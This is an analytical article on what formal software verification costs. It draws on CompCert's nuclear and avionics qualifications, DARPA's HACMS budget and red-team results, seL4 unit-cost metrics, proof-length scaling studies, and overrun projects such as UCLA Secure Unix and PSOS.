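In April 2015 Leroy gave a talk titled "How much is CompCert's proof worth, qualification-wise?" at a seminar on qualification at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. He doubted that qualifying the compiler would be worth the cost. The organisers' summary, *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* (2015), also warns that needlessly expensive qualification "could do more harm than good", but reports that qualification can be much simpler than academics might aim for.

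Whether qualifying CompCert is worthwhile depends largely on how many projects reuse the evidence. The testing effort saved across those projects has to exceed the effort of producing the evidence. For example, if qualification took ten person-years and saved two on each project, it would break even on the fifth. CompCert's actual figures are not public.

### Nuclear power first, then aircraft

The first reported qualification came in November 2017, when MTU qualified CompCert under the nuclear standard IEC 60880. MTU builds diesel engines for emergency generators at nuclear power plants and uses CompCert to compile the software that controls them. A second paper titled *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence, much of which was unrelated to the proof.

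| Step | MTU's evidence |
|---|---|
| Writing the C source | Coding rules, and an analyser called Astrée that can prove the absence of undefined behaviour |
| Preprocessing | A test suite for one chosen version of the preprocessor |
| Compilation | CompCert's proof, plus a test suite for the unproved parts |
| Assembling and linking | Valex, a tool that compares the final program with CompCert's internal assembly code |

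MTU also had to qualify Astrée and Valex. In return, it could safely switch on optimisation, which it had avoided with its old compiler, and the worst-case processor load fell by about 28%. AbsInt says that CompCert reduced MTU's development time and costs, but gives no figures.

Qualification for avionics took longer. Airbus engineers and Leroy evaluated CompCert for the most critical flight control software in 2011, and already discussed certification in their paper (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues). In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had been qualified for a new multi-function computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional airliners. This was the first time CompCert had received certification credit for critical avionics software.

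AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) reports that, with the credit, formal verification of the source code can now replace some of the tests engineers would otherwise run on the compiled program. AbsInt also sells a kit of qualification material, so other customers may be able to share part of the cost.

AbsInt did the work with guidance from Airbus, and the CompCert project called it "a huge effort". Neither has published person-years or a price, and Kästner and colleagues give no effort figure for the MTU qualification either. The ATR result shows that a compiler with a proof can earn credit in aviation, but it doesn't settle Leroy's doubt about whether the credit is worth its cost.

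### Two budget lines, two schedules

An estimator should list the proof and its acceptance as separate items, each with its own completion date. CompCert was first publicly released in March 2008, more than nine years before its nuclear qualification and about eighteen years before its avionics qualification. Those gaps don't measure how long qualification takes, because the aviation documents on tools and formal methods appeared only around the end of 2011, AbsInt began selling the compiler in 2015, and its developers kept extending it throughout. But they are a reason not to assume that certification credit will arrive as soon as the proof is finished.

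The delay can recur with each improvement. Berard and Kreckel work for Framatome, which uses CompCert in a safety platform for nuclear plants. Their faster memory copying made the affected functions 1.64 times as fast on average and reduced the amount of unproved code in the compiler, but "practical and administrative activities" remained before Framatome could use it in the product. They don't expect a better-verified toolchain to remove any testing of the complete control system. They expect the main saving to come later, when engineers make small changes to a plant's control functions.

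No effort figure exists for either qualification, so a percentage added to the proof cost would be a guess. The estimator should find out which authority will judge the evidence, under which standard and at what level, then ask for a quote from a firm that has qualified a similar tool. Until the quote arrives, the budget should list qualification as an unknown cost, because omitting it would treat the cost as zero.

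## What defense programs paid for verified components

Defense agencies have paid for verified software in drones, helicopters and trucks. The US publishes much of this spending by program and year, whereas the seL4 and CompCert teams reported labor. A program's total covers research, tools, vehicles and tests as well as proof, so it rarely shows what a verified component cost. It can still provide an upper limit if the estimator knows what the money bought and what the program reused from earlier projects.

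### What HACMS built and what it reused

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017. According to DARPA's programme page, *HACMS*, the original goal was to create tools that would generate code from a formal specification, along with a machine-checkable proof that the code met it. The proofs also had to be composable, so that engineers could build a high-assurance vehicle out of high-assurance parts.

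The researchers worked mainly on two aircraft. One was an open-source quadcopter that all of them could use. The other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that only Boeing's engineers could work on. Kathleen Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the researchers tried their tools on the quadcopter before other engineers applied them to the helicopter.

Tools generated the flight-control computer's C code from domain-specific languages, which are small languages designed for one kind of task. The tools also produced proof obligations, which are statements about the code that someone has to prove. A second computer handled mission control, communicating with the ground station and directing the flight-control computer. The mission-control computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for Linux and the camera software.

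Fisher lists several properties that the researchers proved about the whole system:

- The software is memory-safe.
- Malformed or unauthenticated messages can't harm the vehicle.
- The vehicle acts on every authenticated message it receives.

These are valuable properties, but they say much less than a full functional specification. An aircraft could satisfy all three and still fly badly.

HACMS did not have to pay for seL4's original correctness proof because the programme started with a verified kernel and proof libraries that had taken about 20 person-years to produce. Reuse was planned. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2013), part of the agency's annual budget request, describes saving time by building on existing high-assurance systems and tools.

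### The partition that nobody verified

The researchers left Linux and the camera software unverified and relied on seL4 to confine any attacker who took over the partition running them. Fisher calls this a "cyber-retrofit" and compares it to strengthening an existing building against earthquakes. This requires much less proof, but an attacker who controls the partition may still control the camera, and losing the camera could make a helicopter's scouting mission fail. The buyer has to decide which failures are tolerable before leaving code out of the proof.

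Partitions also let an owner spread the cost over several years. In a satellite project described in an abstract for the seL4 (2026) summit, DornerWorks is building a virtual machine on top of seL4 to hold old flight software. Engineers can then move one application at a time into the hardened part of the system, and the satellite software works at every stage. The new components are written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and the abstract doesn't mention proofs about them. Spending on an seL4-based system therefore doesn't necessarily go toward verification.

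### What the attacks tested

A Red Team of professional penetration testers attacked the aircraft at the start of HACMS and after each of its three 18-month phases. The testers had the source code and documentation and took part in design meetings. In the first round, they easily took remote control of both aircraft. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014) reports significant vulnerabilities in all four vehicles the programme was then using.

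Fisher reports that the Red Team failed to disrupt the re-engineered vehicles in any later test, even with full administrator access to the camera partition. According to a DARPA case study, also titled *HACMS*, the testers had six weeks to attack the helicopter and later tried again while it was flying with two test pilots on board. The pilots noticed no difference from the original software.

These results are good evidence that the rebuilt aircraft were harder to attack, but weaker evidence of how much the new proofs contributed, because the researchers also divided the system into partitions and rewrote most of the code. Neither Fisher nor the case study describes a comparison aircraft with the same partitions and ordinary, carefully written code. That comparison would matter to a buyer, who could reuse seL4 and its partitions without paying for new proofs.

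### Reading the budget books

DARPA's budget book for each year has three columns: funding for the last completed fiscal year, an estimate for the current year and a request for the next. To find what a programme received, an estimator should take the first column from a series of books. For HACMS, most of those figures are available:

| Fiscal year | Funding | Earlier figure for the same year |
|---|---|---|
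| 2012 | $8.3m | |
| 2013 | $16.1m | |
| 2014 | $23.9m | $23.1m requested |
| 2015 | $24.0m (estimate) | $29.0m requested |
| 2016 | $20.5m | $34.5m requested |
| 2017 | $10.3m | $13.0m estimated |
| **Total** | **About $103m** | |

The final two amounts come from DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2017, 2018). Requests are a poor substitute for the later figures because they add up to $87m for 2014 to 2016, against $68m in the funding column.

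The work covered by a budget line can also change. DARPA's 2013 budget book listed a separate programme, with a 2013 budget of $7m, for finding hidden malicious functions in commercial devices. It noted that this programme had previously been part of HACMS, so the HACMS figure from before the split includes work on a different problem.

Spending on the technology continued after HACMS ended. In its 2017 budget book, DARPA requested $17m for the first year of Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, a programme that built on HACMS. The technology as a whole therefore cost more than the $103m for HACMS.

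DARPA became more confident that verification was affordable. The 2017 book said that complete verification of an embedded device's operating system "may be within reach" at an acceptable price. A year later, DARPA changed "may be" to "are". Neither entry gives a cost for an operating system.

### Why dividing by lines of code misleads

The DARPA case study says researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines "with formal methods". Comparing the cost per line with seL4's $362 is meaningless for several reasons. Dividing $103m by 80,000 gives about $1,290 a line, more than three times seL4's figure.

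The $103m paid for the quadcopter, the helicopter, other vehicles, penetration tests and research on proof tools. In 2016 alone, DARPA reported retrofitting a military transport vehicle and increasing the automation of theorem provers. Dividing the whole sum by the size of the quadcopter's code therefore overstates what that code cost.

The sum also leaves out work that the quadcopter depended on, especially the kernel proof. This omission makes verification look cheaper, while the first error makes it look more expensive, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

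The line count is also hard to interpret because tools generated some of the C code, and generated code can be much longer than what people wrote. If a programmer writes 1,000 lines in a domain-specific language and a tool turns them into 10,000 lines of C, the cost per line differs by a factor of ten depending on which version the estimator counts. The phrase "rewrote with formal methods" may also cover code that has only a proof of memory safety, not of functional correctness.

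If HACMS paid for all the new work on the quadcopter, the $103m total is an upper bound on what that work cost, or about $1,290 per rewritten line. Adding $3.2m for seL4, the cost its builders published in 2014, raises the bound to about $1,330 per line. The bound fails if contractors or other agencies paid for a substantial part of the work.

At $244,000 a person-year, the higher of the two rates implied by the seL4 papers, $103m would pay for about 420 person-years of labour. If that rate is right, the actual figure must be lower, because some of the money went on equipment and flight tests.

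A component's completion date can lower the upper bound on its cost. HACMS received about $48m up to the end of fiscal year 2014, so a component finished by then can't have cost the programme more than that. Contract awards can lower the bound further, because each one names a contractor and usually describes the tasks. But none of these sums gives a minimum, so while the HACMS budget is evidence against a claim that a similar retrofit has to cost $500m, it doesn't rule out a cost of $5m.

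### The claim of $200 to $400 a line

*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) put the cost of formally verified, high-assurance systems at about $200 to $400 a line for critical code. Three of the six authors worked for General Dynamics C4 Systems, a defense contractor, and the other three, including Klein and Heiser, at NICTA. General Dynamics already sold a separation kernel called OKL4 Microvisor and planned to use seL4 in its products. The paper urged customers to demand comprehensive formal verification for the highest level of assurance, so its authors had an interest in showing that this was affordable.

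The range is based on the costs of only one project, seL4. The paper cites $362 a line for seL4's correctness proof and $78 for its security proofs, for a total of $440, which is above the top of the range. It estimates that a team could repeat the work for half the cost, "or around $200/LOC". The range therefore runs from a forecast at the low end to roughly seL4's actual cost at the high end.

Potts and colleagues also attribute the whole $362 to the proof, although it includes designing and writing the kernel. Their forecast is higher than the one Klein and colleagues gave in the same year, which was $127 a line, or $166 with half of the $78 for security proofs added.

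The range of $200 to $400 per line adds no evidence beyond the seL4 figures, and HACMS doesn't provide an independent test of it either. At those prices, the quadcopter's 80,000 lines would have cost $16m to $32m, well below the $103m ceiling, but $1,000 per line, or $80m in total, would also fit.

Potts and colleagues argue that a system of a million lines may need proofs for only a kernel and a few trusted components, a few tens of thousands of lines in all. At their prices of $200 to $400 per line, verifying 30,000 lines would cost $6m to $12m, while verifying the full million would cost $200m to $400m. Verifying less code would therefore save far more than getting the lowest price per line.

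That saving depends on further proofs, which the paper also describes. Someone has to prove that the system starts with the right components and permissions, and that the trusted components preserve the desired property even if an attacker takes over other parts of the system. They also have to prove that the untrusted components' permissions don't let them violate the property, even if those components are malicious. A budget based only on the kernel and the line count of the trusted components could easily miss the proofs about the system's starting state and the untrusted components.

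### Where to look for labour data

Two older projects are better sources on effort, as opposed to money, than a DARPA budget. Richard Smith's *Cost profile of a highly assured, secure operating system* examines LOCK, a secure system developed for the US government. The developers of Tokeneer, an access-control system built for the National Security Agency, also published how much effort it took.

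Before using a percentage from records like these, an estimator needs to know what it is a percentage of. "Assurance was 50%" could mean that assurance added 50% to the cost of ordinary development or that it made up 50% of the total. If ordinary development costs $1m, assurance costs $500,000 in the first case, a third of the total, and $1m in the second.

Cost also depends on the strength of the guarantee. LOCK's developers aimed for A1, the highest level in the US government's security criteria at the time. A1 required formal proofs about a system's design but allowed an informal argument that the code matched it. seL4's second refinement proof establishes that match formally, so a percentage from an A1 project is not a reliable guide to the cost of proving C code correct.

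### PROVERS and the cost of ordinary engineers

HACMS relied on formal methods researchers. A later DARPA programme, Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS), aims to let ordinary software developers and systems engineers use formal methods tools. If it succeeds, it could lower costs because more people could do the work, even if each proof took as many hours as before.

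In December 2024, BAE Systems (2024) announced a $6m PROVERS contract. The company said current tools are slow and hard to learn, and that engineers have to rewrite proofs whenever the code or specification changes. Under the contract, BAE supplies a military system to demonstrate how the tools fit into development and certification, and its engineers tell the tool developers how to make them easier to use.

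The contract therefore pays largely for a realistic test site and for feedback. The announcement doesn't name a property to prove or the number of lines to verify, so the $6m can't be converted into a cost per line. At $244,000 a person-year, that sum would pay for about 25 person-years of work of all kinds. The $6m is one contractor's award, not the budget for PROVERS.

*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) describes similar work within PROVERS. Electronic warfare systems detect, jam or protect radio and radar signals. The team showed engineers different types of formal methods tools and asked which they would be willing to add to their normal work. It also collected the engineers' requirements, proposed a way to classify the safety requirements, and reviewed open-source tools that might apply.

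All of this happens before anyone proves anything about the code. In surveys the report cites, experts named engineers' lack of training as one of the main barriers to adoption. The seL4 cost figures don't include training or fitting tools into an existing team's routine, so a company that plans to use its own engineers has to budget for both.

The 2026 summit abstracts also describe INSPECTA, a Collins Aerospace project connected with PROVERS that is building development tools for seL4-based systems. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University explains that engineers write a contract stating how each component must behave, then can use it for formal verification, automated tests and checks while the system runs. The teams are now adding AI agents that write models, contracts and code, and that test and verify the results. People step in at specified points to make design decisions, check the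 properties and audit the results.

Hatcliff says the new capabilities significantly speed up development. The abstract gives no hours, error rates or comparison with a team that worked without them, so an estimator can't yet use the claim to lower a cost estimate.

In the other project, a team verified an Ethernet driver for a deployed system. Gus O'Hanley of Galois, a formal methods company, describes using CN, a tool for verifying C code. Researchers at the University of Cambridge developed CN, and it matured considerably during PROVERS. Because time and money were tight, the team verified an existing driver instead of writing a new one in a language designed for proof.

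With a limited budget, the team took parts of the system on trust. It replaced seL4's system calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications, and it reverse-engineered a model of the network device from Intel's datasheet. Another speaker at the summit, Liam Murphy, warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. O'Hanley's abstract doesn't include the cost of the work, but even a low figure would need to be reported with these assumptions.

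### The records side by side

| Case | Property proved | Size | Effort or money | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS quadcopter | System-wide properties such as memory safety and safe handling of messages | About 80,000 lines rewritten | Part of about $103m | Ceiling only; one year is an estimate |
| HACMS Little Bird | The same kinds of property | No line count in the case study | Part of the same $103m | Ceiling only |
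| Price given by Potts and colleagues | Functional correctness and security | Based on seL4's 8,700 lines | $200 to $400 a line | One project's cost and a forecast, from authors with an interest |
| BAE's PROVERS contract | None named in the announcement | One military system | $6m | Reliable as a contract value, but not a proof cost |
| INSPECTA | Contracts for components and systems | Several autonomous platforms | None given | Claim of greater speed without a measurement |
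| Ethernet driver | Specifications for the driver's functions | One driver and a device model | None given | Described only as a tight budget |

Funders could get better records by asking for them in the contract. Contractors already track hours for billing, so they could report separate totals for specification, proof, tools, training and code changes. They should also count handwritten and generated lines separately, and state which property they proved about each component. To test the central aim of PROVERS, a contractor would need to record how long ordinary engineers took to complete and repair proofs, and how many hours specialists spent helping them.

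## Turning past effort into unit costs

To apply one of these records to a new system, an estimator divides the recorded effort by some measure of size, then multiplies by the size of the new system. The choice of measure can change the answer severalfold. For seL4, the usual units give these values:

| Unit | Value for seL4 | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars per source line | $362 | Pay rates, and which tasks the total includes |
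| Person-years per thousand source lines | 1.3 to 2.7 | Whether tools count as effort and unverified code as size |
| Proof-to-code ratio | 19 | How much the specification demands, and how compactly people write |
| Person-years per thousand lines of specification | 2.2 | How detailed the specification is, and whether effort grows in proportion to it |

Both ends of the range in the second row come from one project. Dividing the 11 person-years of refinement proof by all 8,700 lines of C gives 1.3 person-years per thousand lines. Dividing the 20.5 person-years that include tools and specifications by the 7,500 lines that Trustworthy Systems counts as verified gives 2.7. An estimator can use either figure, provided they count the new project's effort and lines the same way.

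Some people instead quote a multiple of the cost of ordinary software. The 2014 seL4 paper gives about two. Heiser's 2016 blog post gives two to three, based on a comparison with Pistachio, an unverified microkernel that a similar university team had built a few years earlier. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives about five, compared with well-engineered embedded systems. A multiple is therefore useful only with its baseline.

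### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Heiser wrote *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* after reading a peer-reviewed paper that compared verified systems by their proof-to-code ratios. The ratio was 20 for seL4 and 5 to 10 for three systems verified with solvers, which made verification look several times more efficient than it had been in 2009. Heiser obtained the sizes behind the ratios, and the table below gives them for four of the systems, in thousands of lines. CertiKOS is an operating system kernel, SeKVM is a hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines), and Ironclad is a set of server applications with the software beneath them.

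| System | Method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof per line of code | Proof per line of specification | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proof assistant | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 | 11 |
| CertiKOS | Proof assistant | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 | 2 |
| SeKVM | Proof assistant | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 | – |
| Ironclad | Solver | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 | – |

Heiser gives person-years only for seL4. The figure of 2 person-years for CertiKOS comes from its developers, who had published an earlier version of the kernel in 2015. It is unclear whether the figure includes that earlier work.

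His main objection is that a high ratio may just mean a more complete guarantee, as in the `sort` example. seL4's specification is 3.5 times as long as CertiKOS's, although its code is only 1.3 times as long.

The amount of code can also vary for the same specification. Suppose a plain sorting function takes 10 lines, an intricate one takes 40, and each needs 200 lines of proof. The ratio of proof to code is then 20 for the plain function and 5 for the intricate one.

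Heiser adds that comparing ratios makes sense only if proof length grows in proportion to system size. If it grows with the square of the size, doubling the system doubles the ratio, even when the team works just as efficiently. The counts can also be unreliable. One of the anonymous systems had a ratio of 7.5 in the published comparison and 2.3 in the figures its developers later gave Heiser, some of which they had updated.

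The same six numbers for seL4 and CertiKOS, the two systems with effort figures, give very different comparisons depending on the unit. seL4 took about four times as much effort as CertiKOS per line of code, but 1.6 times as much per line of specification. If effort should grow with the square of specification length, CertiKOS took more than twice as much effort as seL4 after adjusting for that length.

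The ratio from finished modules is a reasonable guide to the next module in the same project, where the same people prove the same kind of property about similar code. Heiser goes a little too far in calling the ratio "meaningless", but it does fail as a comparison between projects, which is how most people use it.

Lines of proof are an even weaker guide to effort when a solver finds most of the proof. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, interviewed 14 experienced users of Dafny. One contributed a function that applies a percentage discount to a price. Dafny couldn't prove that the result is never negative until the programmer added a one-line hint about multiplication. That hint counts as one line, however long the programmer took to work out what the solver was missing. The interviewees also spent time on work that adds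 few lines, such as making proofs robust against changes in the solver and reviewing specifications, source code and the code Dafny generates from it.

### Sizing the work from a specification

Managers of ordinary software projects sometimes estimate a program's size in function points, which measure the amount of functionality in its requirements. The seL4 researchers tested COSMIC, an international version of this method, on each of the kernel's calls. seL4 had no requirements document, so they counted function points from the user manual. They then counted the lines of the specifications and C code that each call uses.

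Klein and colleagues report that the length of the C code had a correlation of 0.92 with the length of the abstract specification and 0.95 with that of the executable specification, where 1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none. Its correlation with function points was 0.19, which could easily be chance. Function points were no better at predicting the length of the specifications.

An estimator can therefore use a formal specification to predict the amount of code, or existing code to predict the length of a specification, but shouldn't expect to predict either from a manual. The evidence comes from one kernel, and Wilson (2013), in a review of *Formal Specifications Better Than Function Points for Code Sizing*, hoped to see the study repeated on other systems. Wilson also asked whether a formal specification saves enough effort to justify writing it. A verification project needs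 the specification anyway, so the estimate takes little extra work. seL4's two specifications took perhaps half a person-year, so a buyer could pay for that stage first and then ask for a price for the proof.

### How proof length grows with the statement

*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) looked for a relationship between the size of a statement and the length of its proof. It covered 15,018 lemmas (proved statements that other proofs can use), whose proofs total about 215,000 lines. The lemmas came from six Isabelle projects. Four were parts of the seL4 verification. The others were JinjaThreads, which formalises a dialect of Java, and a verified SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true.

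They measured a statement's size by counting the distinct definitions needed to write it, including the definitions behind those definitions. *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) gives an example in which property A has size 100, property B has size 200, and the two share no definitions. A property C, defined as "not A or not B", then has size 303: the 300 definitions behind A and B, the symbols for "not" and "or", and C itself. Mentioning B a second time would not increase the size.

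The length of a proof was the number of lines used to state and prove the lemma, plus the lines for every other lemma it relied on, each counted once. A three-line proof that used an eleven-line lemma therefore had length 14. Lemmas from earlier projects added nothing to the length.

For each project, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

proof length = a × size² + b × size + c

and calculated R², the share of the variation in proof length that the curve accounts for. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.85. The lowest value came from the confidentiality proof, where a cluster of lemmas mentioned the kernel's whole specification while stating something much more general. For example, "C or not C" has a size of 305 but is true whatever C means. The researchers therefore calculated an idealised size, leaving out any definition that the proof never used. "C or not C" then has size 2, and R² rose in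 all six projects.

| Project | Lemmas | R², raw size | R², idealised size | Main theorem: actual lines of proof | Main theorem: lines given by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4: invariants of the abstract specification | 2,790 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 32,214 | 34,900 |
| seL4: first refinement | 4,143 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 67,856 | 57,100 |
| seL4: integrity | 724 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 8,116 | 6,100 |
| seL4: confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 19,579 | 9,200 |
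| JinjaThreads | 5,215 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 39,821 | 16,900 |
| SAT solver | 481 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 21,788 | 9,200 |

Matichuk also tried straight lines and exponentials, which fitted badly, and found that adding a cubic term hardly improved the fit. The evidence for a quadratic relationship within these projects is good, but there are two problems with using that relationship to forecast.

The idealised size is known only after the proof is finished, because until then nobody can be sure which definitions the proof will use. Klein and colleagues reply that an engineer could remove the obviously irrelevant ones in advance. That is plausible, but the R² for forecasts made this way would probably fall between the values in the two columns.

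The curves are also least reliable for a project's main theorem, where a buyer most needs them. The last column of the table shows the proof length that each project's own curve predicts from the idealised size of its main theorem. (It omits the constant c for the first refinement, which Matichuk's table seems to misprint. The other constants are below 300 lines.) The prediction is too low for five of the six projects, and less than half the actual length for three of them, although Matichuk fitted each curve to lemmas from the same project.

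Using one project's curve to estimate another would be worse. For a statement of idealised size 500, the curve for the abstract invariants gives about 8,700 lines of proof, and the curve for confidentiality gives about 400. Both curves come from proofs about the same kernel, but the confidentiality proof could reuse years of earlier lemmas without adding them to its line count.

In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck, Matichuk and colleagues repeated the analysis on a public library of 215 Isabelle projects. R² was above 0.7 in 50 of them and between 0.5 and 0.7 in another 50. The rest had a lower R² or too few lemmas to fit a curve. Software verification projects fitted best, but even among the best fits the coefficient a ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. Blanchette and colleagues concluded that statement size alone isn't enough to estimate proof length.

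### From single lemmas to whole systems

All of this concerns individual lemmas and their proofs. The claim that the effort for a whole system grows with the square of its specification's size is an extrapolation, but there is a sensible argument for it: every operation must preserve every invariant, so doubling the number of each quadruples the cases to prove. The seL4 team suspected that effort grew this way for its own kernel before anyone measured it.

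Klein and colleagues relate specification to effort by combining the quadratic result with the finding that effort rises linearly with lines of proof. They point out that one study counted definitions in the statements of lemmas, while another counted lines of specification for each kernel call. Nobody has shown that these two measures rise together. None of the studies compared the specification of a whole system with the total effort spent on it.

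We can use Heiser's table to roughly check forecasts of lines of proof, but not of effort. The forecasts below start from seL4's 165,000 lines of proof and scale them by the length of each system's specification.

| System | Actual lines of proof | Linear forecast | Quadratic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiKOS | 95,000 | 47,000 | 13,000 |
| SeKVM | 24,000 | 57,000 | 20,000 |
| Ironclad | 33,000 | 118,000 | 84,000 |

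The quadratic rule's estimate is close for SeKVM but too low by a factor of seven for CertiKOS, where the linear rule does better. Both rules give estimates that are far too high for Ironclad, whose developers used a solver. Heiser drew similar curves by eye and read off a fivefold advantage for solvers, though he said he wasn't claiming that the curves predict anything. The sizes in his table suggest an advantage of 2.5 to 4 times.

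For a large system, the estimate depends heavily on whether proof size grows linearly or quadratically. Matichuk estimates that verifying 100,000 lines of code in seL4's style would take tens of millions of lines of proof if growth is quadratic. seL4 itself has about a tenth as much code and about 500,000 lines of proof in total, so linear growth would give 5 million.

Neither rule can cover every program. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and proving that the search never succeeds means proving a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years. A program with 100,000 lines of complicated code might be easy to verify because it returns immediately without running any of them. Matichuk answers that most of the software people want to verify resembles neither example, because programmers already have informal reasons to believe that it works.

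### Doubling seL4, then dividing it

Suppose a company wants a kernel with twice as much specification as seL4 and already has the tools and libraries. Its estimate would start from the 11 person-years that seL4's two refinement proofs took.

| Case | Calculation | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear growth | 11 × 2 | 22 |
| Quadratic growth | 11 × 2² | 44 |
| Quadratic, in four equal independent modules | 4 × 11 × 0.5² | 11 |
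| The same, if dividing the system adds 20% to the specification | 4 × 11 × 0.6² | 16 |
| Quadratic, with 70% of the specification in one module and 10% in each of three others | 44 × (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) | 23 |

Each of the four equal modules has a specification half the size of seL4's, so under the quadratic rule it needs a quarter of the effort. In general, dividing a system into k equal modules divides the proof effort by k. Heiser, who worked out this rule, calls it "vastly over-simplified". Real modules differ in size, their specifications usually add up to more than the original, and someone has to prove that the modules together do what the whole system should.

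The table doesn't include that last proof. With four equal modules, it could take up to 33 person-years before the division stopped saving effort. The final row matters more because many designs have one complicated core surrounded by simple parts. Separating the simple parts still saves almost half the effort in that case, but nearly all the remaining effort goes into the core.

If effort grows linearly with system size, dividing the system into modules saves no effort and adds the work of composing them. An estimator who assumes quadratic growth for the undivided system and then counts savings from dividing it relies on the same uncertain rule twice.

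### What BilbyFS and CertiKOS add

Heiser's group tried a more modular approach on BilbyFS, a file system for flash memory. They wrote it in Cogent, a language they had designed for verification. The Cogent compiler translates a program into C and produces a proof that the C matches a description of the program in Isabelle. People then only have to prove that the description meets the top-level specification.

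Heiser's 2016 post gives 0.6 person-years per thousand lines for BilbyFS and 1.4 for seL4, a reduction of nearly 60%. The seL4 figure matches the 11 person-years for the refinement proofs, spread over about 8,000 lines. The comparison looks like strong support for modularity, but several other things differed too:

- The compiler did the job of seL4's second refinement. That proof took 3 of the 11 person-years, so removing it would by itself have lowered seL4's figure from 1.4 to about 1.0.
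- Cogent's type system rules out some errors that the seL4 team had to exclude by proof, such as pointers to invalid objects.
- The team finished the proofs for only two operations, `sync()` and `iget()`, with 500 lines of Cogent between them. The remaining operations might need further invariants, which would raise the effort for these two as well.
- A line of Cogent is not a line of C. Klein and colleagues describe the language's error handling as unnecessarily verbose, and extra lines make the cost per line look lower.

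Because the proof was incomplete, Klein and colleagues claim a saving of only a third to a half. Neither they nor Heiser separates the effect of the language from that of modularity, so the figures don't show how much a modular design would save in ordinary C.

BilbyFS also shows that proof-to-code ratios can mislead. The proof for `sync()` has 5,700 lines for 300 lines of code, a ratio of 19, the same as seL4's in Heiser's later table. Judged by that ratio, Cogent saved nothing on this operation.

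The saving wouldn't carry over to a microkernel. Cogent normally forbids two references to the same changeable data, and a kernel's data structures are full of such references. Heiser says that if seL4 had been written in Cogent, much of it would have ended up in separate C libraries, which people have to verify by hand. He also doubts that dividing seL4 into modules would help, because almost everything in the kernel is connected to everything else.

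CertiKOS is the best evidence against him. In *CertiKOS*, Gu, Shao and colleagues (2016) describe a kernel that runs on several processor cores at once, which the verified version of seL4 did not. They proved each module correct at its own level of abstraction. According to Reid's reading note, the code and proofs form more than 30 small layers, each adding one feature. If 2 person-years covers the whole job, this kernel took less than a fifth of the effort of seL4's refinement proofs.

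Heiser replies that every supposedly similar but more modular system he has seen gives up some generality or speed. That could explain why CertiKOS's specification is so much shorter. But the count may also cover only the top layer, with the specifications of the lower layers included in the 95,000 lines of proof, which would explain why CertiKOS has so much proof for its specification. We can't tell from the published sizes which explanation is right, so a buyer whose kernel could be simpler than seL4 should ask for a quote on a layered design before accepting seL4's unit cost.

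### Choosing a unit for a budget

Person-years per thousand source lines is the most practical unit for a first estimate, because it can be calculated from most project records and a company can apply its own pay rates. The estimator should take the figure from a project with a similar specification, tools and structure, and check which tasks it covers. Once the new system has a specification, its length can be used for a second estimate. If the new system is much larger than the old one, the budget should show one estimate that assumes effort grows linearly with size and another that assumes it grows quadratically, because the evidence doesn't justify choosing between them.

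Klein and colleagues suggest improving the estimate during the project by starting with a model from an earlier one and refitting it as the team completes proofs. This requires the team to record hours separately for each module or operation, which the seL4 team did not do. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* page, where the newest study dates from 2015, still lists predicting the remaining time once a project has started as an open problem.

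## Late, abandoned and overrun verification projects

The unit costs from seL4 and CompCert come from finished proofs. Other teams finished late, ran short of money or settled for proving something smaller, and a contingency has to allow for all of these outcomes. They need separate treatment because they don't always occur together. A team overspends when it uses more person-years than planned. It can finish late without overspending if it goes unfunded for a year, and it can abandon its original goal while staying on time and within budget.

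### UCLA Secure Unix and PSOS

UCLA Secure Unix was a 1970s attempt to verify an operating system kernel by refinement, the method seL4's builders later used. Klein and colleagues report that the UCLA team spent 5 person-years and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the implementation proofs. The team concluded that invariants took most of the proof effort, as they later did for seL4. Klein and colleagues give no planned total, so the overspend is unknown.

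Progress on a specification is a poor guide to progress on a proof. After 5 person-years, this project had completed 90% of its specification but only 20% of its proofs. Suppose half of that time went into each. At the same rate, the remaining proofs would have taken another 10 person-years, for a total of about 15. If the specification had instead taken 4 of the 5 person-years, the total would have been about 9. In either case, a manager who knew only that the specification was 90% complete would have expected a far smaller total.

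The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) shows how long a formal design can take, but it isn't a clear case of a failed proof. According to *PSOS Revisited* (Neumann and Feiertag, 2003), researchers at SRI began the design in 1973, finished it in 1980 and continued related work until 1983. They specified a system of 17 layers in a formal language, but carried out only "simple illustrative proofs". Neumann and Feiertag, who both worked on PSOS, write that it would be incorrect to call it a proven secure system. "Provably" meant that someone could in principle prove it secure.

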